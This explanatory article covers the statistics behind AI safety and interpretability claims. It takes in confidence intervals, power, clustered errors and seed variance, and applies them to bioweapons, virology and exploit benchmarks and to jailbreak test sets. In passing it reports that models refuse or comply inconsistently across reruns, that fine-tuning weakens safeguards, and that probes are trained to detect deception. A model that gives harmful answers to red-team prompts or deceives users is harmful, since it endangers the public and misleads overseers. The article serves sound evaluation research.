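# Sample sizes and statistical power behind interpretability and AI safety evaluation claims

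## What is the sample behind a claim about an AI model?

In safety evaluations, AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers test language models for abilities that could enable serious harm, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and for unwanted behaviour such as deceiving users. In the related field of interpretability, researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Researchers in both fields draw general conclusions, for instance that a model lacks a dangerous skill or that an internal signal represents deception. They often base these conclusions on small samples, such as a few dozen questions or ten volunteers. They can use statistical theory to estimate how far the results from a sample could differ from what is true in general.

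### A score on 33 questions

Biosecurity staff at the consultancy Deloitte wrote a test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic reported results on it in the system card for its models Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. A system card is the document in which a developer reports the safety tests of a released model. Experts with doctorates in the subject had answered the same questions, and to reach Anthropic's threshold, a model had to match or beat them on at least 27 of the 33, a little over 80%. A model that did so on 26 would miss the threshold by one question.

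Each question is an item, and each attempt by the model at an item is a run. The score of 26 out of 33, or 79%, is an estimate, since nobody cares about these particular 33 questions for their own sake. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes to treat the items of a test as random draws from an unlimited, unseen population of possible questions. The quantity of interest is the model's average score over that whole population. Another 33 draws would produce a somewhat different score, and the standard error is the typical size of the gap between such a score and the true average. For items that a grader marks right or wrong, it is

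SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of right answers and n the number of items. The formula follows from two facts: a single right-or-wrong item has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent items divides the variance by n. For 26 out of 33 the standard error is about 7 percentage points.

A confidence interval turns this into a range. The textbook interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 65% to 93%, but it is unreliable for short tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 items with known true scores. Even at 100 items, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every item right, the textbook interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. Bowyer et al. recommend the Wilson interval (or a Bayesian equivalent), which includes every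 true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error recalculated for each rate. For 26 out of 33, it runs from about 62% to 89%.

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval means that, over many repetitions, 95% of the intervals computed this way contain the true value. Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly misread it as a 95% probability that the true value lies inside one particular interval.

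Our hypothetical model might be far below the threshold or well above it, and 33 items are too few to tell which. The real models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, each beat the experts on 17 of the 33 questions, and the Wilson interval for that score, roughly 35% to 67%, does not include the threshold. Anthropic's concern about the result was that the human grading was unreliable, which the interval does not account for.

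A threshold turns an estimate into a decision, and the decision can go wrong in two ways. Suppose the true danger line is 80% and the alarm goes off at 27 correct answers. A model with a true rate of 75% would still reach 27 about one time in four, by luck. That is a false positive, or false alarm. A model with a true rate of 85% would fall short about 22% of the time, which is a false negative. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real; in this example it is 78% for a true rate of 85% and 96% for a true rate of 90%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a design would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. Here it is a true rate a little more than five points above the line. (These figures assume independent items and faultless grading.)

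### What more items buy

The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many items. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals for two observed scores.

| Items | Standard error at a score of 50% | Interval around 50% | Interval around 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | 33.2% to 66.8% | 74.4% to 96.5% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 40.4% to 59.6% | 82.6% to 94.5% |
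| 300 | 2.9 points | 44.4% to 55.6% | 86.1% to 92.9% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 46.9% to 53.1% | 88.0% to 91.7% |
| 3,000 | 0.9 points | 48.2% to 51.8% | 88.9% to 91.0% |

Intervals are widest near 50%, because p(1 − p) is largest there.

Ignoring the width of confidence intervals can make noise look like a discovery. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* re-examines a paper in which Mirzadeh and colleagues rewrote 100 school mathematics problems in 50 versions with new numbers, and found it noteworthy that models' scores varied between versions. One small model, Llama-3-8B, scored 74% on the original problems and between about 69% and 81% on the rewritten sets. The Wilson confidence interval for 74 out of 100 is 65% to 82%, which contains that whole range, so the variation needs no special explanation.

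Safety tests stay short mostly because good items are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues point out that specialised tests, which still challenge strong models, often have tens to hundreds of items per task; a collection of 510 annotated legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million. The need for secrecy also limits the supply, since a model may have seen any published question during training. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), includes an exploratory test of whether the model can predict the outcome of biology experiments. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics.

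Repeating an item takes less work than creating a new one, and developers often collect many runs per item. But the extra runs only make the estimate for that item more precise. One of Anthropic's tests for Claude Opus 4 consisted of a single programming task, removing near-duplicate lines from a file, and the model succeeded in 15 of 46 runs. The 95% Wilson interval for its success rate on this task is 21% to 47%. Anthropic meant the test to help rule out a general ability to do software tasks of two to eight hours, and for that claim the number of items is one.

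A model's score also depends on how the developer combines repeated runs. On a set of creative biology questions, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but taking the best of 30 attempts at each question raised its score to 0.81. Anthropic preferred the average, reasoning that an adversary could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. In cybersecurity exercises, an attacker usually can tell which attempt worked, and Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* counts a challenge as solved if the model passes at least once in 30 attempts. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 challenges by that rule. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who sees only "18 of 35" could mistake it for the success rate on a single try.

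Runs of the same item also resemble one another, so a pooled count overstates the information. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones collected. *Mind the GAP* (2026) compared how six models acted as agents under different prompts, with about 252 trials per model and prompt condition, and put its minimum detectable effect at 10 to 13 points. Those trials were three runs each of about 84 configurations, so the effective sample size lay somewhere between 84 and 252. To its credit the paper repeated the analysis with one run per configuration, and 13 of 16 significant differences survived. (Related items cause the same trouble, and the next section takes up the correction for it, along with the gain from comparing two models on identical items.)

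### Items, people, excerpts and models

The unit to count as the sample depends on the claim. For a benchmark score, it is the item, with runs grouped within each item. For an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help, it is the person. In Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, groups of 8 to 10 participants spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. A grader may score dozens of steps in each plan, but this doesn't increase the sample size, because a participant's skill affects every step of their plan.

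In interpretability research, a sample can consist of a model's activations. For example, researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier, to read a property such as dishonesty from activations labelled "lie" or "truth". A text yields a separate set of activations for every word or word fragment, so ten thousand labelled activations may come from only a few hundred texts, and the effective sample size may be closer to the number of texts.

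A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature is one direction or unit in the activations, proposed to represent one concept. Features come without names, so each is given a feature label, a short description of what seems to activate it. A person or another model writes the label after reading text excerpts on which the feature is active, and those excerpts are the sample behind the label.

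A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. Researchers look for circuits by disabling or altering parts of the model as it runs on a set of prompts, so the prompts are the sample.

Claims about a training method also require counting the models trained with it. The claim that a certain kind of training makes models more honest covers all the models that the method could produce. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the data, so the same method produces a different model when the seed changes. Asking one trained model a thousand questions measures that model precisely, but the sample size for the method is still one.

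A study can test each model on many questions and still have too few models to support its claim. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined whether benchmarks for the safety of AI agents measure anything besides general ability. The individual scores were fairly precise, with a median standard error of 1.6 points on 500 items from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. But the paper studied how scores on different tests vary together across models, and its main cross-benchmark comparison had only 18 models. With 18 data points, the smallest correlation it could detect with 80% power was 0.62, on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship. It had only about a 35% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4. Asking each model ten times as many questions would have helped little, because the study needed more models.

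### Missed dangers and false alarms

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A non-significant result doesn't show that there is no difference, but people often read it that way. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* found 278 non-significant results in the abstracts of that field's papers, and the abstracts presented 63% of them as evidence of no effect.

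The inference fails because a weak test misses real effects. *Replication of null results* gives the basic arithmetic: a study with 80% power comes up empty 20% of the time when the effect is there, and a study with less power does so more often. Safety tests can have much less. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), HarmBench, a widely cited set of 400 prompts that try to draw harmful answers out of a model, has 18.7% power to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1%. A developer who made its model twice as safe would usually see no significant change, and neither would one whose rate had slipped from 0.5% back to 1%. (The same 400 prompts may still put a useful ceiling on one model's harm rate, a separate calculation that belongs with tests in which no failures occur.)

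Showing that a difference is negligible requires an analysis designed for that purpose. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, recommends equivalence tests and confidence intervals, among other tools. In an equivalence test, the researcher states how large a difference would matter, then checks whether the data exclude differences of that size. A confidence interval that merely contains zero is not enough. *BudgetBench* (2026) warns that such an interval in its own comparisons establishes "neither equality nor equivalence".

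Conventional error rates guard more strictly against false positives than false negatives, which is the wrong priority for a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. Convention tolerates a 5% rate of false positives and, with 80% power, a 20% rate of false negatives. That makes some sense in a field where the main danger is a literature full of spurious discoveries. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a false positive means delay, extra safeguards and refusals that annoy legitimate biologists, while a false negative could mean releasing a model that helps someone start an epidemic. False positives still matter, because a developer that treated every ambiguous score as proof of danger would soon have no reason to run tests.

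If the danger line on the 33-question test stays at a true rate of 80%, a developer who presumes safety and requires significance at the 5% level would declare a model dangerous only if it scored at least 31. That rule would miss a model with a true rate of 90% about two times in three. A developer who presumes danger and requires the same level of evidence would declare a model safe only if it scored 21 or less. Scores from 22 to 30 meet neither standard. The imaginary score of 26 is in that range, so the verdict on it depends entirely on where the burden of proof lies.

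In at least one close case, Anthropic has put the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. In the uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, participants with the model scored 63% on average, against 25% for the control group, a ratio of 2.53. The company had said in advance that a ratio of 2.8 or lower would keep the risk acceptable, but it concluded that the result was too close to rule out the capability being tested and released the model with stricter protections as a precaution. Anthropic later judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of the company's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and it deployed Claude Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards it had used before.

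## How many questions and runs does it take to tell two models apart?

Developers often compare two models, such as a new version and the old one, or a model before and after safety training. Both scores contain error, so a gap of a few points may be due to chance. The number of questions and runs needed to rule out chance depends on the size of the gap and the sources of random error.

### Four sources of noise

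Suppose model A scores 65% on a test and model B scores 62%. The test may happen to contain questions that suit A. A may also have had a good run, because a language model picks each word fragment of its answer partly at random. The hardware and the set-up, such as the wording of the instructions, can shift scores too. A's lead may also come from a lucky training seed, which matters if a developer wants to credit A's training method.

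In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They tested three models, each in two software frameworks, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which ask a model to fix real bugs in open-source programs. They repeated every test ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a reported gain of two or three points from a single run could easily be noise.

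Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always takes the most probable fragment, did not remove the variation. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. One changed fragment then alters everything after it. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the first 93 fragments were identical, but then one run searched a single file while the other searched the whole directory. Only the second run fixed the fault. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents using business software, three runs of one task scored between 0 and 0.679 out of 1, although the software started in the same state each time.

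Grading also adds noise, though possibly less than sampling does. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which uses a panel of AI graders, found that sampling new answers produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as grading the same answers again.

According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging over more items, prompt wordings and repeats shrinks the noise from each of them. Adding items does not change the effect of a fixed choice, such as the temperature or the scoring method. To see that effect, the evaluator has to change the choice and test again.

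### The sample-size formula

Miller writes the score on item i as

s_i = x_i + ε_i

where x_i is the model's average over many runs of that item and ε_i is the luck of one run. If a developer runs each of n items K times, the variance of the average score is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n

Var(x) measures how much the items differ in difficulty for the model, and E[σ²] is the average variance between runs of the same item. Repeating items shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, a model's success rates on different items are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Compared with one run per item, two runs cut the variance of the model's average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

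Lowering the temperature can remove run noise without repeated runs, but Miller advises against it. At temperature 0, a model might always correctly answer a true-or-false question that it used to get right 60% of the time, and always miss one that it used to get right 40% of the time. The run noise disappears, but Var(x) triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeats can't reduce that. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found a similar trade-off in real results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Run noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and item noise at 0.2, while the total barely changed.

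Giving both models the same items helps more. Models tend to find the same items hard, so part of the luck of the draw cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other item by item. The item variance of the difference is

ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B)

Miller's example uses an ω² of 1/9, which corresponds to a correlation of 1/3 between the two models if success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. (Miller states a correlation of 0.5, which would make ω² 1/12.) If the models answer separate sets of items, the covariance term disappears and ω² is 1/6.

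The number of items needed to detect a true gap of δ is then

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

At a 5% significance level and 80% power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. Without run noise, detecting a 3-point gap requires 7.85 × (1/9)/0.03², or about 969 items. Using separate items for each model raises this to 1,454. An evaluator can avoid run noise only by reading the model's answer probabilities directly, which works for multiple-choice questions but not for long tasks. The table adds run noise of 1/6 for each model.

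| Runs per item | Items needed, same items for both models | Items needed per model, separate items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,876 | 4,361 |
| 4 | 1,696 | 2,181 |
| 10 | 1,260 | 1,745 |
| No run noise | 969 | 1,454 |

With single runs, pairing saves only 11% of the items, because run noise swamps the part that cancels. Repeats also have a price: ten runs of 1,260 items come to 12,600 runs per model, against 3,876 single runs. A developer with a large supply of items should therefore use new ones, and a developer with a short, fixed test should repeat it. On 33 items, the length of the bioweapons test in the previous section, the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of about 33 points with one run per item and 19 with ten. (It is only a rough guide for so short a test.)

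Miller's variances are invented, but Wang measured real ones across more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items, two models that each solve about half the items must differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison of single runs to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. After pairing, run noise was larger than item noise on most tests, so averaging helped a great deal.

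Wang's rule of thumb for paired single runs is that the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one model's score. On 500 items with scores near 50%, that is 2.2 points, so a gap needs to be about 4.4 points to be significant. All of Wang's data come from tests with correct answers, so it is still unclear whether the rule holds for tests of refusal or deception.

*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variance in scores to repeats, but this need not contradict Wang, because the figure covers only shifts that raise or lower the scores of a whole run. If a model changed its answer on one item and not on others, that change would be counted in the quarter of the variance that *ReasonBENCH* leaves unexplained.

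Readers of a published chart usually don't have item-by-item results, so they must rely on the error bars. Arawjo (2026) points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI companies often draw bars extending one standard error either side of the score, which cover the true value only about 68% of the time. If two such bars just touch, chance alone would produce a score difference at least that large about 16% of the time, assuming equal and independent errors. For two 95% intervals that just touch, the figure is about 0.6%.

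### Related items

The formula assumes that questions are independent, which isn't true of many tests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for every pair of questions in the same group, such as those about one passage. The term is positive when a model tends to do well or badly on both questions. For an Anthropic model on DROP, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much information as 1,030 independent ones.

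The size of the correction follows from a short derivation. Take k groups of m items each, where every item has variance σ² and any two items in the same group have correlation ρ. The sum of one group's scores has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², because each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρσ². Dividing by m², and by k for the average over groups, gives

Var = (σ²/km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of items by it gives the effective sample size. The same formula applies to repeated runs. *Mind the GAP* ran 252 trials per condition, three for each of 84 configurations. If ρ were 0.5, these would be equivalent to 126 independent trials.

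Qiu (2026) checked the formula in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* using GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues' set of rewritten school mathematics problems, in which each template yields many versions. For a small mathematics model, ρ within a template was 0.74. One hundred problems made from 10 templates therefore have a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66 and an effective sample size of 13. When Qiu drew such tests repeatedly, the scores had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 points for tests with 100 different templates. Ordinary 95% intervals for the 10-template tests contained the right score only 51% of the time.

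The formula predicts that the standard deviation will grow by a factor of √7.66, or about 2.8, and Qiu measured about 3.5. The textbook version assumes an unlimited supply of templates. Qiu's 100-template tests used a large part of a small supply, so they resembled one another more than independent draws would. With a correction for this, the prediction almost exactly matched the measurement.

Coding tasks from the same software project are much less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, ρ was about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

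Clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of groups. If all 40 tasks come from one project, the results contain no information about how projects differ. In that case, the intervals Qiu computed by resampling whole projects never contained the right score. Qiu suggests taking ρ from earlier results instead, and public results from ten other systems were enough to plan a test of a typical new system.

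### Intervals for short tests

Miller's method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues consider this reliance appropriate for tests with thousands of items but not for tests with fewer than a few hundred. Their simulations from the previous section covered 80,000 tests. For each of four test lengths, they used 100 random success rates and simulated 200 tests at each rate.

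The textbook interval fails for two reasons. It estimates the noise from the score itself, so a lucky score close to 100% makes the noise look smaller than it is. It is also symmetrical around the score, so it can extend above 100%. For a model that solves 19 of 20 items, the textbook interval runs from 85% to 105%, while the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%.

For 19 successes out of 20, the exact Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 75% to 99.9%. It guarantees at least 95% coverage, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, an assumption about which success rates are plausible, and updates it with the results. A prior that treats every rate as equally plausible gives 76% to 99%, about the same as the Wilson interval. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, performed badly on short tests.

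For simple scores, the choice between Wilson and Bayesian intervals hardly matters. It matters more when a short test has related items or when two models answer the same few items. In simulations of those cases, the non-Bayesian intervals fell well short of their nominal coverage, and a Bayesian model of the clusters or pairs did much better. The Bayesian model also gives the probability that one model is better than the other, which is what most people want to know. When Bowyer and colleagues reran the simulations with true success rates that didn't match their uniform prior, coverage was generally no worse than with the textbook method, which addresses the usual objection that the prior is arbitrary.

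Many safety tests produce data with several levels, with runs grouped by item, items grouped by topic and several models taking the same test. *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), fits hierarchical models to such data. In these, the success rate on an item depends on an overall level plus adjustments for factors such as the AI model and the topic. The framework treats the topic adjustments as draws from a common distribution, whose spread it estimates from the data. The estimate for a topic with five items therefore draws on data from the other topics and moves towards the average, while the estimate for a topic with 500 items hardly moves.

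AISI applied the framework to GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, where language models solved some tasks every time and others never. A statistical model that assumes one success rate for all tasks of a given kind can't describe such results, and one that lets the rate vary from task to task fitted better. When comparing two language models, the framework estimated differences similar to those from conventional tests, so its main benefit was a fuller account of the uncertainty. In safety work, a hierarchical analysis also carries a risk. If a language model does alarmingly well on the only five items about one weapon, the analysis could pull that result towards an average that looks harmless.

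### The fixed test or the population behind it

All of this assumes that the evaluator cares about questions beyond those in the test. In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's expected score on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its expected score on the wider population of similar questions. NIST notes that evaluators often don't say which one they are estimating, although the two require different calculations. Comparing 22 AI models on three benchmarks, NIST found that hierarchical models of the kind just described, which it calls generalized linear mixed models, could estimate generalized accuracy correctly and use the data more efficiently than plain averages.

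The error bar can be three times as wide when a result is meant to cover similar tasks, not just the ones tested. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved an average of 34.4% of 500 coding tasks over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. That average is accurate to about ±1 point for those 500 tasks. The ordinary formula for a single run gives a standard error of 2.1 points, which implies that the choice of tasks also contributes about 1.5 points, since variances add. The ten-run average is therefore accurate only to about ±3 points for the population of similar tasks.

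Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate that detecting a 2-point gain on the fixed 500 tasks takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

Wang thinks the fixed target is rarely the right one. Suppose two models each give the same answer every time they see a given question, and one gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right while the other gets 52. Repeating the test would always reproduce the 2-point gap, but another 100 questions could easily reverse it. Wang makes exceptions for tests where the specific questions are what matters, such as a published list of driving-test questions or a famous unsolved problem.

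There are also reasons to treat a benchmark's questions as a fixed target rather than a sample from a larger population. Test writers create or collect questions without drawing them at random from a defined population, so the population is partly a fiction. A model's score on a fixed set can also be estimated from far fewer questions. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) estimated models' scores on the whole of MMLU from 100 carefully chosen questions, less than 1% of the total, with an average error under 2 points. This is useful for tracking a known benchmark, but the estimate provides no more information about the population than the full benchmark does. For most safety claims, the population is still the better target, because an attacker has no reason to stick to the questions in the test.

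### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average also doesn't show how a model's successes are distributed across tasks. The agent that solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try solved 52.9% at least once in five tries, but only 15.5% on all five. If every task had been equally hard for it, those last two figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. The agent could do some tasks reliably and others hardly ever, while its success on a large group in between depended on chance.

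Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for the same pattern in tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. Their 544 prompts form 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

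Models probably fail more often on the exam than on everyday tasks, because the exam includes an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it in four tries. For the consistency score, the effective sample size is closer to 136 families than to 544 prompts, so the top score of 92.4% has a rough Wilson interval of 87% to 96%.

Consistency matters for safeguards because a user who is refused can ask again. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites a measurement in which varying the sampling seed and temperature changed whether a model refused or complied on about a quarter of prompts, on average.

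### Training the model again

Running one model repeatedly doesn't show how the same model would behave if it were trained with a different seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned versions of two models, some of which differed only in the seed. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, and even harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* summarises the 2025 paper as finding that a model's overall harmfulness changed with the seed.

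Changing the training seed doesn't always shift scores by more than ordinary test noise. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. Significant differences were more common than chance would produce on Natural Questions, a question-answering test, but less common than chance would produce on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

Some safety effects are large enough to hold up when training is repeated with a new seed. *DACE* (2026) describes a method that trains a model against an attacker that improves alongside it. The paper compares this method with a rival on one 7-billion-parameter model, using three seeds for each method. The main differences in safety were 10 to 100 times the spread between seeds. The paper concludes that any ranking of the two methods on willingness to answer harmless requests or on following instructions was noise.

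Three seeds give only a crude estimate of the spread. If results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the observed one. Differences as large as the main ones in *DACE* are still convincing, but smaller ones need many more models. If the difference between two training methods equals one standard deviation across seeds, detecting it with 80% power takes about 17 trained models per method. *SHARD* (2026), which presents another safety-training method, sampled five answers per prompt from two of its trained models because the team lacked the resources to retrain every model with several seeds. The paper acknowledges that this was no substitute.

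## How many items, runs and people do dangerous-capability and misalignment tests use?

These tests use anywhere from a single task to a few thousand scenarios. Anthropic used two long tasks, among other tests, to judge whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone obtain a dangerous virus. It used sets of 41 to 869 targets to judge the model's skill at attacking software. Developers' trials with people have had about ten participants per group, and the largest public trial in a biology laboratory had 153 in total.

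### Capability tests

Most rows in the table below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic published the card in September and announced an upgrade in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The other rows cover OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and biology tests that developers used in 2025.

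The last column gives a 95% Wilson interval unless the table states another measure. The interval's sample size is the number of items, not runs. Where the table lists no score, the interval is calculated for a score of 50%. An asterisk marks a result whose interval crosses its threshold. A dash means that no figure applies or that none is given.

| Test | Items | Runs per item | Threshold | Result | Interval |
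|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 | 2 | – | above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 | 0.46 to 1 * |
| Virology Capabilities Test, Mythos 5.1 | 322 | – | 22.1% (expert average) | 58% | 53% to 63% |
| Evading DNA-order screening, Mythos 5.1 | 10 | – | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| RNA design, Mythos 5.1 | 1 | 8 | 75th percentile of 57 people | above | – |
| Virus shell prediction, Mythos 5.1 | 1,000 | 8 | score of a public protein model | above | about ±0.03 |
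| Bioweapons knowledge, Claude Opus 4 | 33 | – | 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 35% to 67% |
| LAB-Bench: SeqQA | 600 | – | expert average | – | 46% to 54% |
| LAB-Bench: FigQA | 181 | – | expert average | – | 43% to 57% |
| LAB-Bench: ProtocolQA | 108 | – | expert average | – | 41% to 59% |
| LAB-Bench: Cloning Scenarios | 33 | – | expert average | – | 34% to 66% |
| Predicting experiments, GPT-6.2 | 21 | – | none | – | 30% to 70% |
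| ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 | 41 | 10 | none | 222 of 410 | 39% to 68% |
| Firefox 147, Mythos 5.1 | 50 | 5 | none | 245 of 250 | 90% to 99.6% |
| OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5.1 | about 830 | 1 (assumed) | none | 17 full exploits | 1.3% to 3.3% |
| ExploitGym, Mythos 5.1 | 869 | – | none | – | 47% to 53% |

The result with an asterisk comes from two tasks in which the model plans how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish. With only two scores, 0.81 and 0.87, the interval for the average over similar tasks is 0.84 ± 0.38, capped at 1. For a reader who cares only about these two tasks, the relevant uncertainty is how much scores vary between runs. If that variation had a standard deviation of 0.1, Anthropic would need about 385 runs to show that an average of 0.81 reflects a true score above 0.80. The company already applied the safeguards that go with the threshold, so the close result made little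 practical difference.

The Virology Capabilities Test covers problems that arise in virology experiments. The version that Götting and colleagues published in 2025 has 322 questions, and the interval in the table assumes that Anthropic used them all. Mythos 5.1 is far above the expert average, but the test can't separate it from its predecessors, Claude Mythos 5 (59%) and Claude Opus 5 (55%). Those two models ranked in the opposite order before Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, with Opus 5 at 59% and Mythos 5 at 56%. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, and the interval supports that view.

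LAB-Bench is a collection of questions about practical laboratory biology, and the table gives the sizes of four subsets in its public release. A model that scored 50% on Cloning Scenarios could have a true rate anywhere from a third to two thirds. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added expert scores to six chemistry and biology results that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, so those three scores would also earn an asterisk. (In the virology test the experts had faced a harder answer format than the model.)

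Reed and colleagues also looked at the 33-question bioweapons test in the report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published no sample question, so an outsider can't tell whether the test calls for recalling facts or for planning, or how detailed an answer must be. For the same reason, readers don't know what kind of questions make up the wider population that the interval of 35% to 67% describes.

In the DNA-screening evasion test, a model tries to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus but pass the checks of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic's lower threshold for concern requires success with all ten pathogens, so a model with a true success rate of 90% would meet it only 35% of the time. Mythos 5.1 succeeded with one. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that a passing design would work in reality.

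For two other biology tests, the threshold comes from a sample. In the RNA test, a model studies measurements of RNA sequences, predicts the scores of new ones and designs better ones. Anthropic compares the model's average over eight attempts with the 75th percentile of 57 people who did the same task. With only 57 people, the true 75th percentile could lie anywhere from about the 36th-lowest to the 50th-lowest score. One of the eight attempts by Mythos 5.1 beat the best person's prediction score. The interval for its true success rate is 2% to 47%, so "matches the top performers" could describe something the model does rarely or almost half the time.

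In the virus shell test, a model predicts which of 1,000 altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell will assemble properly. The measure is AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random working shell above a random failed one, where 0.5 is chance. If half the shells worked and the AUROC were 0.7, the confidence interval would be fairly narrow, about ±0.03. But all 1,000 shells are variants from one virus, so the sample size for a claim about viruses in general is one.

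### Cyberattacks and AI research

The cybersecurity tests use many more runs than targets. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Anthropic ran each flaw five times in each of two modes, one of which urges the model to continue if it gives up early. Treating all 410 runs as independent would give an interval of 49% to 59% for the rate of full exploits, compared with 39% to 68% if the 41 flaws are the sample. The correct width depends on how similar the runs of each flaw are, but the wider interval is safer for claims about other flaws.

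The Firefox test may have even fewer independent targets than its 50 crash categories suggest. Each attempt starts from one category, but the model can survey all of them and pick whichever it finds easiest to exploit, so in principle all 245 successful exploits could use the same few flaws. The result still shows that the model reliably finds an exploit when one exists, which may be what a defender wants to know. It is weaker evidence of how many different flaws the model can exploit.

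A large test can also yield few events of interest. OSS-Fuzz has about 830 entry points into open-source programs, and Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program at 17 of them, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. Anthropic describes this as a step up from both. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the lead over Opus 5 but a plausible one for the lead over Mythos 5. Even if Mythos 5.1 had succeeded on the same 13 targets as Mythos 5 plus four more, chance alone would give all four extra targets to the same model one time in eight.

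None of these cyber tests has a numerical threshold. Anthropic uses the evidence as a whole to place models in one of two tiers, depending on whether they can carry out whole operations without human help. More runs would therefore not settle which tier Mythos 5.1 belongs in.

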